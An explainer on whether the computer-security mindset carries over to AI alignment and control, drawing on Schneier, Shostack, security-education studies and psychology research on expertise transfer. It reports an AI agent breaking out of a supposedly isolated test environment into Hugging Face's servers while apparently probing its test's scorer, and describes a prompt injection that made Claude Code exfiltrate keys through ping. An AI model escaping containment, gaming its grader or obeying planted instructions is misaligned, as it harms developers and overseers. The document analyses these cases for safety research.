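# Does the security mindset carry over from computer security to AI alignment and AI control?

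## What is the security mindset, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, as well as how its designers intend it to work. The phrase comes from computer security, which protects software, networks and data from attackers. Over the past decade or so, people who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence have adopted it, prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Some of them think AI developers badly need people with this habit. Computer security experts can meet that need only if the habit carries over, so that someone who learned to find holes in web servers could also find them in an AI system, or in a plan for making one safe.

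### Schneier's definition

The best-known account of the security mindset is *The Security Mindset*, a short essay the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published in March 2008. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. Another of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove they are his. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

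Bruce Schneier wrote that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, whereas the security mindset "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". Engineers among his readers objected that they think about failure all the time. But one of them, who had spent 17 years as a test engineer at an electronics plant, said he was professionally paranoid about how equipment breaks down by itself, "not about how people can deliberately break it". Another reader, Pat Cahalan, drew the same line between failures that nobody intends, such as those from a flood or a lightning strike, and failures that an intelligent opponent causes. Schneier's definition holds up well enough if it is limited to failures caused by somebody who looks for the weak point.

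Hardly any of Schneier's examples need a computer. He claimed that good security people can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift, or vote without trying to work out how to vote twice. He praised a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had undergraduates publish security reviews of traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dorm rooms. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, asked how a thief could do the same. A later blog entry that Schneier tagged "security mindset" is about a mathematics teacher who for fifteen years had shown pupils a cipher based on the telephone directory. Each letter of the message becomes the phone number of someone whose surname starts with that letter, so decoding it seems to require reading the whole book. One eighth-grader suggested just ringing the numbers and asking people their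 names, which the teacher, who is shy, had never thought of.

So under this definition, the security mindset is already a general habit, which people can apply to ant farms and ballots as readily as to software. Schneier was unsure whether anyone can teach it, but firm that it differs from knowing a field. He wondered about the dealership's liability and insurance, but called those questions "domain expertise" and said the important thing was to notice the weakness and question it.

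Schneier asserted this without testing it. His examples also favor his claim, because everyone knows shops, the post and polling stations as a customer. A reader who signed as George Smiley pointed out something Schneier had left out, that the company posts worker ants and never a queen, so the victim of the prank receives insects that cannot found a colony. Someone could notice the trick without knowing any entomology, but would need some to judge how much harm it could do. Most people are much less familiar with AI models than with ants.

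### Alignment and control

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is hard because developers train a modern model on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust the model until it behaves well on the cases they try, but they cannot tell from the result what it will do in other cases. *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares testing a model to running a background check on an employee, which is useful but does not guarantee good behaviour.

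AI control is the work of keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to defeat the safety measures. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, coined the term in December 2023. Their paper *AI Control* calls an AI controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is "egregiously misaligned", meaning that its goals are badly at odds with its developers'. For a shopkeeper taking on a cashier, alignment corresponds to finding somebody honest and training them well, and control corresponds to counting the till every evening so that a thief would not get far.

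AI control planning deliberately assumes that the AI may be hostile and hiding it, and asks what it could get away with. This doesn't require believing that any existing model is plotting. *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company assumes "for security-planning purposes" that a powerful agent could be misaligned and could try to evade oversight. Redwood's researchers also plan for a hostile model, so they measure whether a model is able to subvert the safeguards, not how inclined it is to do so. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "control" more loosely, to mean the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. Redwood's sense is narrower because it starts from a system that resists.

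### Habit, method and judgement

Psychologists call applying something learned in one setting to another "transfer". Transfer is near when the settings are alike and far when they are not. Moving from software security to AI involves both. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands or visit websites as well as answer questions, runs on ordinary servers with ordinary passwords, which security engineers already understand. The model itself is much less familiar to them.

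Asking whether "the mindset" transfers is therefore too coarse, because it covers three things that could each transfer without the others: the habit of noticing possible failures, the methods that security teams use, and the judgement of which problems are hard and which solutions work. The division is this reference's own, and in a working professional the three are mixed.

Schneier's recent work on AI looks very much like the security mindset applied to a different subject. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's AI software and models. OpenAI had been testing the AI's hacking ability with its safety filters switched off, in an environment the company believed it had isolated from the internet. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) compares this to the old story of the genie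 who grants a wish to the letter. An agent asked to save money on a phone plan, for example, might cancel the plan. A filter for bad instructions would not help, because the instruction was fine. The paper proposes that the industry measure the gap between what people say and what they mean, and calls this measure the Genie coefficient. In 2008, Schneier had suggested practising the security mindset by asking whether one could follow the letter of a law and get around its spirit. In the 2026 paper, he applied the same question to a request made to a machine.

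This is modest evidence. Schneier and Raghavan noticed the problem after the break-in, and AI safety writers had already described it. *AI safety mindset*, an entry on the older explainer site Arbital, opens with Schneier's contrast and warns of systems that find unforeseen ways to optimise whatever they are optimising. Schneier and Raghavan also seem to have got a detail wrong. They thought the AI was after the answers to its test, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Schneier and Raghavan's general suspicion was sound, but it took people who had studied what these agents did to explain this case.

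Security's methods are easier to define than its mindset, because people can write them down and pass them on. A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. A red team is a group of people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Layered defence, or defence in depth, means putting one safeguard behind another so that the system doesn't depend on any single one. AI researchers have adopted much of this vocabulary but use it more loosely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how it could "be exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm". This is broader than the security definition because it includes harm that involves no attacker.

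In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers with decades of experience in operating systems, networks and related fields applied their usual methods to AI agents. They assumed that an attacker controls part of what the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. They treated the model itself as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. They then matched each of eleven real attacks to the established security principles it violated.

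One of the eleven involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent, when it read the file, collect secret keys from the developer's machine and send them out in the address look-up performed by `ping`, a command for checking a network connection. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. The researchers classed this as a violation of least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the permissions its task requires, and a security engineer with no experience of language models could have made the same diagnosis.

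The researchers had more trouble finding a fix. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent has no fixed job. The user describes a task in ordinary language, the task may change halfway, and a person or program has to keep working out suitable permissions from the wording. The researchers present this as an open problem, so the method carried over only as far as finding and naming the fault. The team also includes specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make machine-learning systems fail on purpose, so their success is little evidence of how well a newcomer to AI would do.

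Judgement is the most valuable of the three if it transfers, but also the most dangerous if it only seems to. In an attack called SQL injection, for example, a careless website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Security engineers have long had a good remedy, the "prepared statement", in which the programmer fixes the command first and the database treats the visitor's text only as text. An engineer who then meets prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a language model will read, recognises the problem and may well try the same remedy.

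A language model takes in its instructions and the document it is working on as a single stream of tokens, the fragments into which the software cuts text. Nothing in that stream enforces which part has authority, so the fix of separating instructions from data isn't available. Developers have tried marking which text is which, but persistent attackers have kept getting through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that this will remain true of every defence that relies on the model itself, and argues for placing the limits outside it. An engineer who felt this problem was already solved would have been wrong, but the older suspicion of any filter that attackers can keep probing has served rather well so far.

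Security specialists disagree on this. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that AI systems have become much better at resisting prompt injection over the last few years, and took this as a reason to expect progress on genie-like behaviour as well. Both views can be true if ordinary attempts now fail more often but determined attackers still succeed. But the two views would lead a developer to spend money differently, and experience in security does not by itself settle which one to follow.

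Some practitioners carry over much broader lessons. *Security Mindset*, a post on what two decades of software security failures teach about alignment, is by someone who has attacked and defended systems for a living since September 2000. Its author used to tell software developers that "security doesn't happen by accident", and the post concludes that alignment won't either. That may well be right, but people learned that rule from systems they design piece by piece, and applying it to models they train needs a separate argument.

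### Why the answer matters

AI companies are already acting as though a good deal carries over from computer security. In its plan for AI control, Google DeepMind (2026) proposed treating untrusted agents like a rogue employee who already has access to the office, and based its threat models on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. "We borrow a lot from security," Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, said in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, has been making the case to security specialists in a talk called *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*.

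The work such people should do once hired depends on which of the three they bring. If they mainly bring method, a company can assign them threat modelling and red teaming beside colleagues who understand the models. If they also bring judgement, they should have a say in whether a system is safe to release. Choosing them is also difficult. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky worries that people who lack the mindset cannot easily tell who has it, and so may hire an adviser who merely talks well about risk.

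The same goes for public warnings. At the end of July 2026 *Foreign Policy* ran an essay on the Hugging Face break-in, which Schneier (2026) lists in *Essays* with the line "Attempts at control are futile." A legislator who reads that line has to decide how much Schneier's distinguished career in cryptography and security should count in a verdict about AI. If only the habit transfers, that career is a reason to listen to him about what might go wrong, but it gives him no special authority on what cannot be fixed.

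The third area where the answer matters is training. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, part of an AI safety textbook, describes this kind of testing as adopting the adversarial mindset common in cybersecurity. If that mindset is general, a course like Kohno's, which uses examples such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes, would be an easy way to prepare students for it. If it comes from close knowledge of one kind of system, students would do better to spend the same hours breaking language models.

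## Is the security mindset a single ability, and can it be taught?

If the security mindset is one general ability, an AI company could recruit anyone who has it, whatever field they learned it in. If it is several skills that tend to occur together in security professionals, the company has to ask which ones it needs and which carry over to unfamiliar systems. There is little evidence on which is true, and much of it is self-reported.

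### One attitude or several?

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset. From recurring themes in the interviews, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, identified three connected aspects. Monitoring is watching for anything odd that might bear on security, investigating is finding out whether there is a flaw behind it, and evaluating is judging how much the flaw matters in its wider setting.

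The student who got her car back from the dealership by giving her last name did all three. She noticed how little the attendant asked for (monitoring), worked out how a thief could use this (investigating), and considered whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax (evaluating). Schneier left evaluating out of the mindset, whereas Schoenmakers and colleagues include it. The difference matters because if evaluating is part of the mindset, at least that part probably needs new domain knowledge in each field, as judging the ant-farm prank took some entomology.

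Schoenmakers and colleagues also report that the three aspects develop differently and have different effects on people's work and private lives. Most of the professionals spoke well of the mindset, but they described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships, none of which appeared in the earlier literature on the security mindset. Some readers who commented on Schneier's 2008 essay had made similar complaints. One said people objected to his analysis, as something only a criminal would think of, when they should have objected to the poor security. Emmett Shear, a programmer who wrote the code and handled security at a company he had founded, said he could not do both on the same day. If Shear is typical, an AI developer would do better to have different people build a safeguard and attack it.

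The interviews cannot show that the security mindset is a distinct ability. Schoenmakers and colleagues took their description of it from existing literature and interviewed people who recognised themselves in it, so they learned what people who believe they have the mindset mean by it. Auditors or detectives might have described the same three steps. The study also did not measure how good the 21 interviewees were at finding flaws, and a suspicious person can still miss them.

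A reader of Schneier's essay, signing as YWo, had made much the same objection in 2008. YWo wrote that engineers, police officers, intelligence analysts and accountants all think about failures in their own domain, and that talk of a special worldview only makes security people feel unique. Another reader answered that most people they knew did not think this way. YWo added that people in all these jobs probably take the habit into other areas too. If so, the habit transfers, but it is not limited to security specialists, and an AI company could also look for it among accountants.

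In *Against Mindset* (2018), Arne Padmos found little evidence that a single attitude lets people think like an attacker. He instead proposed several security-relevant attitudes, each linked to a role in developing a system, and showed how teachers could use them to design a curriculum. On this view, there is no general answer to whether the security mindset carries over to AI. Someone who breaks into finished products would bring a different attitude from someone who decides which parts of a system may trust each other, and each would presumably do best in the job at an AI company that most resembled their old one.

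Research on recruitment gives Padmos some support. The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment, a framework for choosing cyber security staff, sorts jobs by whether they are proactive or reactive and whether they call for quick action or slow deliberation. Reactive work needs vigilance and an aptitude for spotting anomalies, which sounds like monitoring. Deliberate work needs the ability to delay a conclusion and weigh risk against reward, which is closer to evaluating. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (Lif, Sommestad and colleagues, 2022) reports that the data so far support this scheme only in part.

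In *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed computer science students about security and found a range of "hacker and attack mindsets" among them, whereas the usual account would predict that a student either has the mindset or lacks it. The students tended to trust other people's code because it was convenient, and they disagreed about who is responsible for security when a team builds software. Their attitudes matched many of those earlier researchers had found in professional developers. So neither a computing education nor a career in software seems to instil the mindset as a by-product.

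Nobody has yet shown by measurement that the security mindset has a common core, and the people who say they have the mindset describe something with separate parts. A common core is still possible, because different security jobs could all depend on the same basic suspicion and differ in everything else.

### "Think like an attacker"

Security people often pass on the mindset by advising others to think like an attacker. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and has written a book about it, has argued against this advice for years. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, Shostack (2008) objected that most people have no idea how attackers spend their days, what matters to them, or how they approach a problem. He compared the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef, when most of them could not plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour.

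Shostack used to advise developers to think like an attacker. In 2006 a Microsoft developer told him that he had no idea how an attacker thought, and that if Shostack expected him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the features customers were paying for in the meantime. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, Shostack (2016) added an argument from foreign policy. Barack Obama had said that tribal division in Libya was greater than American analysts had expected. Shostack argued that if an intelligence service with a budget of billions can misjudge a society that makes no effort to hide, a programmer has little hope of thinking like a foreign army's hacking unit.

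He recommends starting from what the engineer does know, the design of the system. In his method, "STRIDE per element", the engineer starts with a diagram and checks each element for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service (making the system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). At the car dealership, the diagram would show a customer asking an attendant for a car. Anyone checking that step for spoofing would ask how the attendant knows who the customer is. The checklist would therefore lead even an engineer without the student's suspicious mind to the weakness the student found.

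Microsoft had practical reasons to prefer a procedure. It asked the teams that build each feature to take part in threat modelling instead of leaving it to a central group of experts. According to Microsoft, this got everyone thinking about security early, but it also meant the instructions had to be very prescriptive.

The cryptographer John Kelsey defended the old advice in a comment on Shostack's post. He wrote that people who know a system well usually like it and spend their time collecting reasons why nobody could break it. As a consultant, he had often found serious problems by sitting down with one of the designers and asking "why can't I do X" two or three times. The designers often had all the information they needed to find these attacks but had missed them because they weren't looking. Kelsey thought that learning what tools attackers have was a separate job that never ends. He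 also believed that some people have the right kind of mind to break things, including some who are much less brilliant than colleagues who lack it. He suspected that this is a talent a person can develop or neglect but probably not create, though he said he had no data for it.

Shostack (2008), in *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"*, agreed that people have trouble seeing flaws in their own designs, which he called "creator-blindness". But he doubted that telling them to think like attackers would fix this, and said that years of doing so had not helped. As a writer, he had learned to catch his own mistakes by reading his drafts aloud, and he saw structured analysis as a similar way to step outside one's own design. He accepted that the best analysts have talent, but insisted that security analysis is a skill that can be taught.

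Kelsey and Shostack were both generalising from their own careers, and Shostack had a rival process to recommend. They agree on more than their argument suggests, because Shostack was criticising advice to ordinary software engineers, not to security specialists. They disagree about what an outsider contributes. Kelsey thinks the outsider keeps asking questions and the insider supplies the knowledge. This is encouraging for transfer, since a security specialist could then be useful on an AI project before learning much about AI, provided they work with someone who knows the system. But Kelsey's clients were building systems with secrets and codes in them, so his experience was always close to his own field.

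According to Shostack, the outsider contributes a procedure that requires a diagram of the system. Engineers can diagram the servers, accounts and tools around an AI model, but not the model's goals, because nobody designed those part by part. The six threats also came from conventional software, and none of them fits well when a model stays within its permissions but pursues something slightly different from what its developers wanted.

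On the security company Veracode's blog, Pete Chestna reversed the slogan "think like an attacker" and told security people to think like a developer. Shostack welcomed this in *Think Like An Attacker? Flip that advice!*, writing that a security "guru" who can't think like a developer should stop asking developers to think like attackers. For someone moving into AI safety, the equivalent would be learning how the people who train models think.

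### Which traits go with good work?

Measurements would settle more than testimony, and armed forces have made some because they have to select recruits. In reviewing earlier work for their Swedish selection test, Lif and colleagues summarise a study of 139 people in various cyber security roles. The study compared twelve measures of ability, personality and motivation with ratings by each person's superiors. Five correlated significantly with the ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Learning orientation, roughly an appetite for learning, correlated at 0.32, conscientiousness at 0.30, problem-solving ability at 0.29, error detection at 0.23 and emotional stability at 0.17. Technical knowledge and extraversion showed no significant relationship.

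This seems to support transfer, because the traits that mattered are general ones that people keep when they change fields. But the correlations are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even learning orientation accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in ratings. With 139 people, a correlation must reach about 0.17 to pass the usual test of significance. Emotional stability barely reached that threshold, and with twelve measures, one may reach it by chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a real but modest link with technical knowledge.

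Everyone in the study also already worked in cyber security, so they presumably knew a fair amount about it. Knowledge may not distinguish the good from the mediocre among people who all know enough to do the job. A security specialist who moves to AI does not yet know enough about the new field, and in this respect is more like a recruit than an established colleague.

Knowledge seems to help recruits. The US Air Force's Cyber Test, in which 148 of the 206 items measure knowledge, correlated at 0.64 with military students' grades, though a general qualification test did better, at 0.73. In Sweden, the general enrolment test explained 20% of the variation in course scores among conscripts training as cyber soldiers. When Lif and colleagues added their own test of computer knowledge, reasoning and error-spotting, the two tests together explained 34%. Only 27 conscripts finished the training,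 so these percentages are rough, and course grades favour people who know the material.

None of the measures that Lif and colleagues list for the 139 captures the security mindset itself, though error detection probably comes closest. Their review also mentions an expert panel that ranked the abilities required for cyber roles in the US military. It placed attention to detail among the most important and originality among the least, which is hard to reconcile with the inventive prankster in Schneier's examples. But military security work may reward different people than codebreaking does.

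Another study in the review found that cyber security personnel were more suspicious than other military staff, especially those who had served longer in such roles. The work may teach suspicion, or trusting people may leave, and either would produce the same results. Suspicion is also only a disposition, which may or may not come with skill at finding flaws.

### Can a course produce it?

Schneier wrote in 2008 that domain expertise, such as cryptography, safecracking or document forgery, is far easier to teach than the security mindset. He made the point more strongly in the computer scientist Charles Severance's interview *Bruce Schneier*, advising students to study whichever branch of security interests them because they are really learning how to think. He said that someone who gets a job securing VPNs, the encrypted links that connect private networks over the internet, "can easily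 pick up how VPNs work".

If that holds for AI models as it does for VPNs, then the scarce part of the skill transfers and the rest can be learned with some reading. But VPNs are closely related to what anyone trained in computer security already knows, and Schneier gave no example of someone learning a distant field as easily. Kelsey's remark that there are always more attacks to learn about suggests that the rest is harder to learn. Yudkowsky also doubts that the mindset can be taught, but does not conclude that the rest is easy.

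Schneier may have had to learn part of the security mindset. His reader Pat Cahalan recalled one of Schneier's own stories about a conference in his cryptography days. A speaker, possibly from the FBI, was describing a side-channel attack, which recovers a secret from physical traces such as a device's power consumption instead of attacking the mathematics. Schneier protested, "But that's cheating", and then understood. In this second-hand account, Schneier already had a great deal of domain expertise but learned a piece of the mindset from someone who had it.

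Kohno's University of Washington course is the best-known attempt to teach the mindset deliberately. Besides traffic lights and safe deposit boxes, his students reviewed smart pill boxes, monitors for elderly people living alone, an Apple backup device and General Motors' in-car communication service, OnStar. Because students apply one way of thinking to many unrelated things, the exercise comes closer to practising transfer than an ordinary security course does. It is unclear whether this works. Six months after Schneier's essay, Shostack remarked that he had not seen a report on how the course had gone. The students also knew they were writing a security review, so even a brilliant review would not show that its author had begun to notice security problems unprompted, which is what monitoring means.

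Other teachers have borrowed the idea. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* has students read Schneier's essay and post two observations in a chat channel, one before the midterm break and one after. Each post earns three points, and simple or unspectacular ideas are welcome. The assignment is a sensible way to get students to practise, but it doesn't measure whether they improve.

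Gregory Conti and James Caroland are known for a harsher exercise, an exam on the digits of pi. Schneier described a similar one to Severance, in which students had to come in the next day and write down the first hundred digits. He reckoned that nobody could memorise that many overnight, so they had to cheat, and any student caught cheating failed. To pass, a student had to study the exam as a system, including where the examiner would be looking and what the rules left out. But students have sat exams since childhood and know them well, so one who beats this exam may still be helpless against an unfamiliar system.

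Some teachers have compared students before and after a course. *Bringing Hardware Security Education to All* (2026) describes security modules added to an existing engineering programme. The autumn 2024 class rated their knowledge of topics covered in the course on a scale from one (none) to four (strong). The average rose from 1.3 to 2.5 for reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and from 1.0 to 2.0 for side-channel attacks.

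The same teachers also asked students whether the security modules had helped with the fundamentals of embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. This question is closer to one about transfer because it concerns a neighbouring subject. In the spring 2024 class 87% said yes, but in the autumn class only 25% did. The results differ too widely to give a reliable answer, and they are based on students' impressions rather than a test.

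*Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) describes a course that brought computer science students together with students from another discipline. Both groups lacked the fundamentals at the start. By the end they could give concrete examples of the threats they had covered, and said they had become better at identifying vulnerabilities and exploiting them in simulated labs. This is modest evidence that beginners without a computing background can learn security. The paper doesn't test whether they could apply the thinking to anything else.

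Švábenský and Cermak ran two courses at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic in which undergraduates learned attack and defence by designing games for others to play (*Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, 2018). To build such a game, a student has to plan the attacker's route and the defender's opportunities together, which most exercises don't require. The students reported that they had understood the topic deeply, and the peers who played the games rated them very highly. These results don't measure whether the skill transfers to other kinds of system, and a student who designs good network attacks may still not know what to ask about the security of a ballot box.

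A stronger design grades students' work rather than relying on their ratings of themselves. In *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024), researchers scored engineering students' security analyses with one rubric for STRIDE and another for systems thinking. Systems thinking here means attending to how the parts of a system relate and how the system looks from different perspectives. The researchers compared earlier classes with a later one that had been taught systems thinking. The classes took the course in different semesters and may have differed in other ways. All the analyses were done for the same course, so the comparison could show whether the later class modelled threats better in that course, but not whether its students did so elsewhere.

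*Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* proposes using foreign-language lessons to teach security thinking to millions of American school pupils. This makes sense only if the mindset is so general that practice with the ambiguities of a second language would help a pupil who later has to defend a network. The paper argues for the idea but does not test it experimentally.

It would not be especially hard to test whether security training carries over to unfamiliar systems. A teacher could take students who had finished a course on web security, and a matched group who had not, and ask both to examine a system new to them, such as the counting of postal votes. People who run elections would then judge which of the flaws the students found were real and which mattered. Some students should get the system without any hint that the exercise is about security, because someone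 who finds flaws only when told to look has learned a method but not the habit of using it. None of the courses described here included such a test.

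## Does expertise in one field help in another?

The security courses have not tested for transfer, but psychologists have tested for it in chess players, scientists and students. Experts working outside their field generally keep their way of working but lose much of their sense of which solutions will succeed. People also often fail to use what they know unless someone prompts them.

### Chess masters and scrambled boards

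Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

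So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon thought years of play had taught him to see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If a person can hold about five chunks in mind at once, and each contains four or five pieces, he can remember 20 pieces or more. Chunks may also explain an older finding by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do. Masters spend their time on good moves because those are the ones that occur to them.

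Chess expertise still helps slightly when the familiar patterns are gone, although psychology textbooks have often cited the random boards as proof that it doesn't. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that used random boards. In 12 of them the strongest players remembered more than the weakest, and the exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. Gobet and Simon thought that a random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and that masters recognise more of them because they know more patterns. On tests unrelated to chess, masters did no better than other people.

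An experienced penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may recognise a badly built login page much as a chess master recognises a familiar position. If so, how much of that skill carries over to a new field depends on how many of the old patterns appear there. The passwords, permissions and network connections around an AI agent are familiar to such a person, but the model's own behaviour may contain only a few recognisable patterns.

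However, Schunn warned in *Acquiring Expertise in Science* that research on simpler tasks like chess may not apply to science, which probably depends more on concepts and procedures. Attacking a system seems to depend on both patterns and procedures, so chess is a limited guide to it.

### Knowing the answer without using it

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied whether people can use the solution to one problem on another that looks different. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would kill the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Few students find this without help; in one of the experiments, 8% did.

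Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it has mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried to solve the doctor's problem. When Gick and Holyoak mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) found the solution. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

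Leaving out the irrelevant stories helped somewhat. In a further experiment, 41% of the students who read only the fortress story solved the problem without a hint. Another group tried the doctor's problem both before and after reading the story. They did no better, with 35% solving it after reading. Once both groups had received the hint, 76% had solved it. Pedone (2001) gives similar figures for this line of research as a whole, with about 30% solving the problem after a story without a hint and roughly another 50% after the hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the basic experiment and again found that the hint made a significant difference. It compares noticing an analogy to remembering to do something one had intended to do.

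Someone hired to attack a company's AI system uses the security mindset as a method, and the job itself is a constant hint to look for weaknesses. A machine-learning researcher who once took a security course and is now designing a training procedure would need it as a habit. Like the students who got no hint, the researcher may know the relevant attack and never think of it. The job is also a weaker hint than the one in the experiment, which pointed to one of three stories the students had just learned. A security engineer may know hundreds of old attacks, and nobody can say which of them resembles the new problem.

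Experts may transfer knowledge from their own field more readily than novices. Schunn cites a 1988 study by Novick that found this, at least on simple problems.

Analogies can also mislead. In another of the experiments, Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 later suggested giving the rays in instalments, compared with 3 of the other 21. Instalments don't work, because they damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had told the students to write down every idea, including ones they rejected, so some may have known that instalments would fail.

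A good analogy also led students to offer fewer other ideas. Students who had read the fortress story with its solution offered, on average, 1.17 ideas besides the correct one, compared with 2.12 for students who had read no story. That does little harm if the analogy is right. *Expertise as mental set*, a 1998 paper, makes a similar point about experts. Their knowledge may confine them to the part of the problem they know, which puts them at a disadvantage if the solution lies elsewhere. An engineer who treats prompt injection as another case of SQL injection risks the same mistake.

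### Experts on someone else's problem

The students in these experiments had no relevant expertise, but a 1983 study by Voss, Tyler and Yengo included people who did. The researchers asked participants to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and having to improve harvests after several poor years. The participants were political scientists specialising in the Soviet Union, political scientists specialising in other regions such as Latin America, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

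According to the summary in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999), both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few general solutions. The chemists and undergraduates skipped most of that work and listed many concrete measures. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The Latin America specialists approached the problem like experts but argued for their answers about as briefly as the undergraduates did.

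The chemists did no better than the undergraduates, although they had far more scientific training. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but not enough knowledge of the subject to use them. If so, a good general skill can be useless in a new field until a person learns some of the basics. The political scientists from other fields presumably knew enough about governments to get started.

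Schraagen (1993), in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, found a similar split among psychologists. He asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. The participants were psychologists who worked on taste and the other senses, psychologists from other specialities, graduate students and undergraduates. The outside psychologists worked as systematically as the specialists, breaking the problem into parts and taking them in a sensible order. But specialists who rated the designs judged the outsiders' much worse. The outsiders' designs were logical but, for various practical reasons, unlikely to work. Schraagen concluded that experts' "form of reasoning remains intact" on an unfamiliar problem, while its content suffers.

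Schunn and Anderson then ran a larger version, in which people could also learn from their results. Participants had to explain why people remember things better when they spread out their practice, a question memory researchers had not settled. The participants were four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who did not, and 30 undergraduates. Each received two possible theories and had up to 40 minutes to design experiments in a computer program that showed them simulated results.

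Schunn and Anderson sorted 13 skills into two groups. Ten should be useful in most sciences, such as keeping experiments simple and designing them to test the theories. The other three depended on knowing about memory, such as knowing which factors tend to affect one another. On the general skills, psychologists from outside memory research matched the memory researchers, and both groups were far ahead of the undergraduates. For instance, all ten psychologists referred to the two theories while planning their first experiment, but 6% of undergraduates with weaker mathematics scores mentioned the theories while designing any experiment. On the specific skills, the outside psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

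This is some of the best evidence that a professional way of thinking can be learned and general. The gap between psychologists and students did not seem to come from intelligence, because undergraduates with high mathematics scores did only slightly better on the general skills than other undergraduates. But all four memory researchers worked out that one of the two theories was wrong, and far fewer of the other participants did. So the outsiders often missed the right answer despite using a sound method.

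The study's expert groups had only four and six people, so it could easily have missed real differences between them. Both groups also belonged to the same discipline. Schunn and Anderson reply that memory researchers and social psychologists go to different conferences, publish in different journals and use different theories, so comparing them is more like comparing two fields. Software security and AI control also have a lot in common, and it is not obvious whether they are further apart than the two groups in the study.

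Schunn and Anderson also explain why a rule that sounds general may not work in a new field. One rule of good science is to investigate anything surprising, but people can follow it only if they know what to expect. The same applies to watching for anything odd, which Schoenmakers and colleagues described as the first part of the security mindset. A network engineer knows what traffic normally looks like at three in the morning, but one who is new to language models may not know whether it is strange for a model to mention, halfway through a task, that it might be in a test.

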